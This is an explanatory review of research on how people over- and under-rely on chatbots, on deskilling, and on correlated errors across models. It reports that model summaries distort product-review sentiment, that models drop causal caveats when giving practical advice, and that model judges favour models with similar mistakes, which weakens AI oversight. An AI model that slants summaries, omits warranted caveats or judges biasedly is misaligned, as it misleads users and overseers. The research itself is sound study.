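People's answers about how much they trust a system can be misleading, though they are much easier to collect than data on their decisions. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw which words in a review had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, a borderline statistically significant difference. The two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

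People rate their trust in a system as a whole, but their reliance on it varies from one answer to the next. Two people may both rate their trust in a chatbot 6 out of 7, even if one rejects its mistakes and the other accepts them.

### When the answer is partly right

Reliance is hard to measure when an answer contains many claims and suggestions, as most chatbot answers do. If a travel plan has eight true statements and two false ones, and a traveler keeps five of the true ones and one of the false ones, the traveler has overrelied on one statement. Leaving out the other three true statements might be underreliance, or the traveler might not have been interested in them. Counting statements also misses other ways the plan may have shaped the trip, such as by omitting the best town in the region. Reliance is even harder to measure in a conversation, because the traveler may have no separate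 first answer to compare with the final one.

Chang Liu, Qinyi Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used the chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan, then measured how much of the false information affected the final work. People who relied on the chatbot more tended to skip reading the task carefully, copy large sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answer. Those who relied on it less read the task first and edited what they pasted. Some people hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false information.

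These patterns could help software detect overreliance as it happens, but they are only correlations. Someone who knows little about a subject may both copy more and miss more errors. Planting errors gives researchers a known set of mistakes to count, but this count leaves out any other errors in the chatbot's answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that when an answer has no clear standard of correctness, relying on a model should count as overreliance if the person does not achieve the desired outcome. This test suits a program that has to run, but it works badly when luck strongly affects the outcome. A patient who follows a model's sound medical advice and stays ill would count as overreliant, while someone who invests their savings on a chatbot's stock tip and makes money would not.

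## What experiments show about overreliance on generative AI

Most experiments on overreliance use questions with known correct answers, because advice about a career or a marriage can't be scored as right or wrong. Researchers either plant errors in a model's answers or choose a task that the model gets wrong by itself, then count how often people accept the wrong answers.

### Doctors with flawed advice

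Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

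Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

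These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, and all the cases were equally hard, the flawed-advice group got only about 62% of first-choice diagnoses right on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so this estimate includes doctors who never saw the errors.

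The course didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, and we can't tell whether it helped at all, since every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient again or order another test, which might expose an error that a written case would not.

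### Consultants inside and outside GPT-4's range

In the best-known trial of professionals using AI, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief introduction to writing prompts. The researchers did not plant any errors. They released the results in 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published them in March 2026.

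One assignment was to come up with a new product and plan its launch, a task GPT-4 did well. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

The other assignment was a brand-strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile spreadsheet figures with hints in interview notes. This case had a right answer. BCG's *How people create and destroy value with gen AI* (2023) explains that the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Consultants answered correctly 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. The average for the two AI groups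 is about 65%, or 19 percentage points below the group without AI.

Oddly, the consultants who had some instruction did worst. The instruction may have made them more confident in GPT-4 without helping them notice where it failed.

The trial also found homogenization, but in the product assignment, where GPT-4 users' ideas were 41% less diverse than those of consultants without it, according to BCG's figures in DataEthics.eu's *Generative AI can improve individual performance and destroy collective performance*. This figure can't be compared directly with de Rooij and Biskjaer's pooled effect because a percentage loss depends on the scale used to measure diversity. The GPT-4 users' work was better, so each of them had good reason to be pleased with the help. The same people, using the same model, produced good but overly similar work on one assignment and accepted a wrong answer on the other.

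GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve the brand case. The 19 points therefore measure what can happen when a model fails at a task that looks no harder than the ones it does well, but not how often such tasks come up.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The consultants had to recommend something, but people can often say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when a chatbot is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions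 incorrectly.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a near-exact repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, in which participants playing for money saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question.

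| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, someone playing for money would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. With money at stake, people asked for the model's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and the results were much the same.

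Participants with AI were also more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, they averaged 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 for those without AI. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The model's advice therefore replaced right answers that some people would have given by themselves, as well as supplying answers where people had none.

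Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that it was. They never saw the model's name, and in most people's experience, chatbots answer film trivia well. The researchers also found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions. If participants expected a model that good, a confidence of 76 out of 100 was not absurd. Their error was to assume that this model was as reliable on these questions as other models are on most questions. It remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

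In experiments by Shaw and Nave at the Wharton School, 1,372 participants accepted the AI's recommendation 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when the researchers had made it wrong, according to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but a difference of 13 percentage points offers little protection against bad advice.

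### Summaries that change the message

A person could look up a wrong answer about a film, but a summary is harder to judge because people read it to avoid reading the original. Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California San Diego found that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases, often making them more positive. They then asked 70 people to read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original.

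That is a difference of 32 percentage points, but the researchers picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. If one summary in four had an effect that large and the rest had none, the average effect would be about 8 points. Participants also only said what they would buy. The models, of which GPT-3.5 was the best known, were small or old by current standards.

It is debatable whether these readers overrelied on the model. They accepted an output that was unfit for its purpose, which meets the definition of overreliance, but they had no original to compare it with and little reason to doubt it. The risk is greatest for people who read only summaries, since they would never see the review that contradicts one.

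### Whether people check

An experiment that records only final decisions can't show why people accepted a wrong answer. They may never have doubted it, doubted it without checking, or checked and missed the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organizations offer to the public. All 18 studies in its summary table examine reliance, but only six examine whether people checked, two examine whether people were skeptical, and none examines both.

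A warning might help people who never thought to doubt an AI's answer, but it wouldn't help those who doubted it but had no way to check it. Blanchard and colleagues found very little direct research on organizations' own chatbots. These may be a special case, because a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has good reason to treat the reply as the airline's official position.

The experiment by Chang Liu and colleagues, which linked accepting planted errors to heavy copying, is one of the few to track what people did as they worked. But its setup encouraged copying. The researchers set time limits that made the chatbot's help necessary, told participants to complete the tasks with it, and warned that their pay might be cut if they did not comply and take the experiment seriously. Some participants may have pasted in whole answers because they thought the researchers wanted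 them to. Most participants were also young people from two universities, with an average age of 22.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified those replies as checking the answer (such as "What is your source?"), challenging it (disputing or correcting it), or accepting it (simply carrying on). Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the replies.

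People therefore question chatbots more often than one might expect from the laboratory results, but the figure is hard to interpret. Biswas and Lin had no record of whether each answer was right, and people should carry on after a right answer. The researchers also couldn't see whether someone checked an answer in another tab. They had to leave out the last answer in every conversation because no message follows it, so the data don't show whether a user pasted that answer straight into a report or spotted an error and gave up. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations, so the average doesn't mean that a typical user questions every fourth answer.

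In the same data, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address, which may help explain why checking is difficult. Some sources may have been lost when the conversations were saved. A user who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" is checking the claim with the system that made it. In a shopping experiment reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, people caught more errors when the interface highlighted doubtful information.

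### Relying too little

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people tend to give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate, even when going halfway would be more accurate. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, which used a classifier rather than a chatbot, people who started with a wrong answer usually kept it even when the AI's answer was right. Similar reluctance appeared in the BCG trial. According to IADS's *How people create (and destroy) value thanks to AI* (2023), the consultants seemed to mistrust GPT-4 where it could help. They also seemed to trust it too much where it couldn't, even after a warning about its limits.

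Underreliance can lower accuracy when the model is good. In a randomized trial that Ethan Goh helped to lead, doctors diagnosed unpublished cases with ordinary medical resources, and half of them could also use ChatGPT. Doctors with ChatGPT scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and ChatGPT alone scored a median of 92%, according to the Lifespan Research Institute's *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*.

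Overreliance can't explain that result, because a doctor who accepted everything in the answers that scored 92% would also have scored 92%. The doctors must have rejected or ignored good advice, or else received worse advice than the researchers did, perhaps because they asked about one symptom instead of entering the whole case. The second explanation would mean that they used the model poorly, not that they distrusted it.

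Members of the public have the same difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which people used leading models to identify a fictional patient's condition and decide what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using the resources they would normally use at home.

These trials fit an older pattern found in a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks and tended to be largest when the AI alone outperformed the person. Many of those experiments used older systems that classified images or predicted outcomes, but the doctors' results suggest that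 the problem remains when people converse with a chatbot.

Whether people more often accept wrong advice or reject right advice depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose they accept right and wrong advice at the rates from the Wharton experiments, and the model is right 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones and reject about 72 of the 980 right ones, more than four times as many. The two mistakes would be equally common if the model were wrong about 8% of the time, though this is only a rough guide because real acceptance rates would probably shift as the model improved. These counts also don't measure how serious the mistakes are, and a nurse who accepts one wrong dose may do more harm than by ignoring 72 good suggestions.

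### Are the planted errors too common?

These experiments arguably use advice far worse than people now get. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of their cases, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong. By comparison, the best current models got only 2% to 4% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong on a single try.

The objection is right about the size of the total loss. In the Pakistani trial, the estimate for the flawed cases implies that an error lowered the chance of a correct first-choice diagnosis from 90.5% to 62%, or about 29 percentage points. If errors affected 2% of cases instead of half, the overall loss would be about 0.6 points, and a good model's benefits could easily outweigh that.

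But people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because they have less reason to check. In the worst case, doctors would follow every error and get all of those cases wrong, a loss of about 1.8 points. The planted-error experiments therefore can't provide a realistic total, but unlike a count of model errors, they do provide an estimate of how often people notice errors.

An average error rate also hides requests on which current models do badly. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. Each scenario contained a correlation that was too weak to establish a cause. For example, if the teams that use a tool most are also the most productive, the tool may have helped them, or productive teams may be quicker to try new tools.

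When the models were prompted for academic scrutiny, 91.7% to 100% of their answers included a warning that the evidence didn't establish a cause. When they were prompted for practical advice, only 6.7% to 18.3% did. Among answers to practical prompts for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, one in 200 included the warning. A short follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored it in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

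Advice without a warning could still be sound, since the tool might really have raised productivity. Okumura also tested no human readers, so the study can't show that managers would act on the answers. But it weakens the claim that serious flaws in current models' advice are always rare, because they were the usual result for this kind of request, even though no researcher had planted them.

An organization can't assume that a figure from any of these trials matches its own risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A hospital could instead use a sample of its own past cases with known outcomes to compare the performance of doctors alone, the model alone, and doctors using the model. If doctors using the model do worse than the model alone, the cases in which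 the doctors and the model disagreed would show whether doctors were rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

Individual users rarely have such data, but they can still check some answers more carefully than others. A manager might use a model to fix the grammar in a report and then ask it which policy the report's figures support. The grammar needs little more than a quick read, so most of the manager's checking time is better spent on the policy advice, starting with whether the figures show cause and effect.

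## What sustained use does to people's skills

Spotting a mistake in a chatbot's answer takes some knowledge of the subject, and people who use chatbots heavily may end up with less of it. People often use "deskilling" to describe three different effects. A trainee programmer who lets a model write all her code may never learn to write it herself. A veteran who does the same may get worse at coding. Or both may think less hard while using the model but still code as well as before without it.

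Researchers can't tell from work done with an AI tool whether someone has failed to learn a skill or lost one, because the tool improves the result. They have to test people without it. To show that the tool hinders learning, they compare learners who had it with learners who didn't. Showing that it weakens an existing skill requires testing people's unaided performance before and after a period of use, preferably alongside a group who never used the tool, in case something else changed in the meantime.

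### Learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes the best-known test, a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced on set problems and then took an exam with no books or laptops. Some classes practiced with only their books and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a guarded version whose instructions contained the correct solutions and told it to give hints instead of answers.

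The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded version raised practice scores by 127% and made no measurable difference to the exam. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the figures behind these percentages. Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the classes without AI gives roughly this:

| | Practice score | Exam score |
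|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded chatbot | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot gave correct answers to the practice problems only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, so it may have taught students some incorrect math. But its effect on exam scores was not significantly worse for exam problems where it had made more logical errors on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students used it as a crutch, asking for answers instead of practicing. The guarded version had the solutions and also withheld them from students, so the trial can't show how much each feature helped.

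Students took the exam at the end of the practice session, so the 17% figure measures what they took away from one lesson, not what they knew at the end of the semester. Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys to measure learning.

Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). That group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to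 the assistant.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The gap between the AI group and the group without AI appeared at every level of experience. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them.

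Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with code, averaged 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged less than 40%. But each of these groups had only two to seven members. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

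### Why some experiments find that AI helps

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later gain narrowly missed statistical significance. The immediate gain may be overstated because more students in the AI group broke the rules on that test. Excluding everyone who admitted doing so cuts the gain roughly in half.

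Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. This makes it hard to argue that AI generally stops people learning. But many of the experiments tested tools built or restricted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot affects learning.

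Differences in what learners ask AI to do probably explain much of the disagreement. In the undergraduate experiment, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% (about seven students) just had it do the work. Graders rated those seven or so students' first essays far above the essays of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. That group is too small to prove much, but Contractor and Reyes also list six experiments that randomly steered some learners away from simply taking answers. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests.

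Study time also matters. The undergraduates were in a laboratory with little else to do, and those who used AI studied for as long as the others. At home, a student who gets an answer within seconds can stop studying.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that the student has to manipulate on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students, with no detectable drop among fifth graders. Response times on supervised placement tests showed no such change.

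On those supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 70% right, they would now get about 64%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could use AI during the test.

This is some of the best evidence about ordinary use over several years, but nobody observed the students using AI. The study times and test results also come from different sets of students, so the data can't link a student's shortcuts to that student's mistakes. The estimated fall in the odds is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). Still, a general decline in math ability would not explain why scores rose when students were unsupervised.

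Longer experiments are less common. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted exercises. Students who were then given scheduled practice in recalling the material did better than those who studied with AI however they chose. Because every student had used AI at the start, the experiment compared ways of organizing practice and did not test whether AI should be allowed.

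### Losing a skill already held

The most cited evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where a non-generative AI system marks suspected growths on live video of the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the system at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

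A fall of six percentage points could mean missed cancers. But this was an observational study with no comparison group, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Doctors who have an AI system may not choose at random which patients to examine without it. The three months before and the three months after also fell in different seasons.

A longer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The seven less experienced doctors had a higher detection rate while they used the AI. After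 it was taken away, their rate was about the same as before they had it, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also counted only polyps of 5 millimeters or more, whereas the Polish figures cover adenomas in general, so it could have missed a decline in spotting the smallest ones. The less experienced doctors were still gaining practice, which might have hidden a loss. But the trial does show that the Polish result is not inevitable.

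Evidence that generative AI erodes existing skills is even more limited, and some suggests the opposite. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not that of junior lawyers.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested adults on fractions, which most had presumably learned at school. Participants solved about a dozen problems, some with GPT-5, which the researchers then removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used GPT-5 got 57% right and skipped 20%, while the others got 74% right and skipped 11%.

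Part of that gap came from a rule that excluded people who did badly on the first twelve problems. Weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the study than weak participants without it. In a larger repeat, Liu and colleagues screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant.

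Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The people without AI had just done a dozen problems themselves, so they were better practiced. Those who had got used to instant answers may not have felt like working out the last three, and pay didn't depend on getting them right. Detecting a lost skill requires an unaided test, but a low score can also come from lack of practice or interest.

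### Putting in less effort

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI in 2025. Shen and Tamkin note that the workers reported less mental effort when they used it, and Contractor and Reyes cite the survey as evidence of a shift from doing tasks to overseeing them. Neither result shows that anyone's abilities declined. Saving effort is a main reason to use a tool, and people may misjudge how much thinking they do.

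*PAUSE* (2026) describes another survey-based study with the same weakness. In Gerlich's study of 666 people, those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This could be because AI weakens critical thinking, or because people who dislike thinking critically use AI more.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues tried to measure effort directly by recording the brain activity of 54 people with scalp electrodes (EEG) as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE*, participants using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called this "cognitive debt", suggesting that people are worse off later.

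Weaker brain connectivity during the writing is roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT was doing some of the work. The claim that using it also harms people later is based on a final session, in which some people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and still seemed less engaged. Only 18 participants remained by then, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

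Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticize the study's small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of detail about the procedures. They also doubt that others could reproduce the analyses. The finding of poor recall is easier to believe than the claim of cognitive debt, since people seldom remember text they didn't compose. But poor recall of an essay doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to write one.

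### When giving up a skill makes sense

People have given up skills before and been better off. Few adults do long division by hand, and hardly anyone thinks they should practice it in case calculators disappear. Giving up a skill is reasonable if the tool that replaces it will be available when needed and the person can still recognize the tool's mistakes.

A calculator usually meets both conditions. Someone who tries to divide 196 by 14 but presses the multiplication key by accident will see 2,744, and a rough sense of numbers is enough to reject that answer. This person has given up long division but kept the skill needed to check the result. People can often check a result they couldn't produce themselves, as when a driver who can't read a map still notices arriving in the wrong town.

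Rismanchian and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from calculators because a student with a calculator still has to choose the method and judge the result, while a student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot hands over both tasks. They call this "cognitive surrender", a term they borrow from Shaw and Nave, who ran the Wharton experiments on wrong AI advice. They also say that calculators and search engines caused no comparable loss of knowledge, but give no figures to support this claim.

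The effect on skills depends on the use as much as on the tool. Someone who asks a chatbot to alphabetize a list of references gives up very little and can check the result at a glance. A programmer who has it write code in an unfamiliar library may notice if the program crashes but miss a security hole. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used AI were furthest behind on finding errors, the skill they would need to check its code.

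How much an outage matters depends on the stakes and on how much warning people get. Someone writing an email can wait for a chatbot to come back, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the plane at once. Bastani and colleagues mention that US aviation regulators urged pilots to limit their use of autopilot for this reason.

Children who don't learn a skill also struggle with later lessons that build on it. An accountant who has forgotten how to add fractions by hand can probably manage, but a twelve-year-old who never learns will have trouble with algebra, including the algebra needed to see that a chatbot has set up an equation wrongly.

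## What happens when many people rely on similar outputs

A mistake that one person copies from a chatbot usually harms only that person and a few others. If thousands of people get the same wrong answer and accept it, the mistake turns up in thousands of places at once, and they can't catch it by comparing answers. How often this happens depends on how similar the outputs are and how often people accept them.

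### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two people make the same request. Each adopts the AI's output with probability r and otherwise comes up with their own. Their results coincide with probability

r²m + (1 − r)²h + 2r(1 − r)x

Here m is the chance that two AI outputs match, h is the chance that two human outputs match, and x is the chance that an AI output matches a human one. Suppose h is 0.05 and x is 0.1.

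| | m = 0.4 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

When the chance of coincidence is 0.29, halving m lowers it about as much as cutting r from 0.8 to 0.5. Varying outputs and reducing reliance are therefore separate ways to lower that chance, and a developer can do the first without changing anyone's habits. Because the formula multiplies m by r², varied outputs help most where people rely on AI heavily. Halving m lowers the chance of coincidence by 0.13 when r is 0.8, but by only 0.05 when r is 0.5.

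The model assumes that two people decide independently, but in practice a convincing answer will persuade both. It also doesn't account for the quality of the shared result. When the answer is wrong, r is the rate of overreliance, and 0.8 is close to the rate at which people accepted wrong advice in the Wharton experiments.

Similar outputs need not increase the average number of mistakes, but they can make many people err at once. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI the same question, 2% of its answers are wrong, and people accept 80% of the wrong answers. If each person's answer is wrong independently, about 16 people end up with an error. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 98% chance that nobody ends up with an error and a 2% chance that about 800 people do. The average is 16 in both cases. This clustering matters little if the question is about film trivia, but 800 investors who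 sell the same share at once can crash its price.

### Why a second opinion may not help

Clustered errors also weaken the usual defence against mistakes, which is to ask someone else. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single reviewer.

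Language models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models from different companies.

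Random picking is a weak baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, including to people. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) addressed a different problem, that accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. They subtracted the agreement expected by chance and counted different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, mistakes still became more alike as accuracy rose, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

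Newer studies have measured what this does to panels of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Its majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

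The "right" answer in that test was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may come from a shared reading of an ambiguous sentence. But models also share errors on questions whose answers are less open to interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

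Voting among models can't help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same 5.2% of a set of math problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate the risk of every model failing at once. However, the 5.2% represents just 17 problems, some of which may have had faulty answer keys.

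Consulting models from different companies seems the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to true-or-false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read another way, the share rose slightly.

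The formula makes this less surprising. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance of a joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 8% has the same effect. A more accurate second model can therefore reduce joint errors as much as a more different one. Diversity still helps when accuracy is equal. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their differences gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. They gave only 0.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 on grade-school math, but 4.3 fewer on a very hard exam, where they also left more questions unanswered.

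### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

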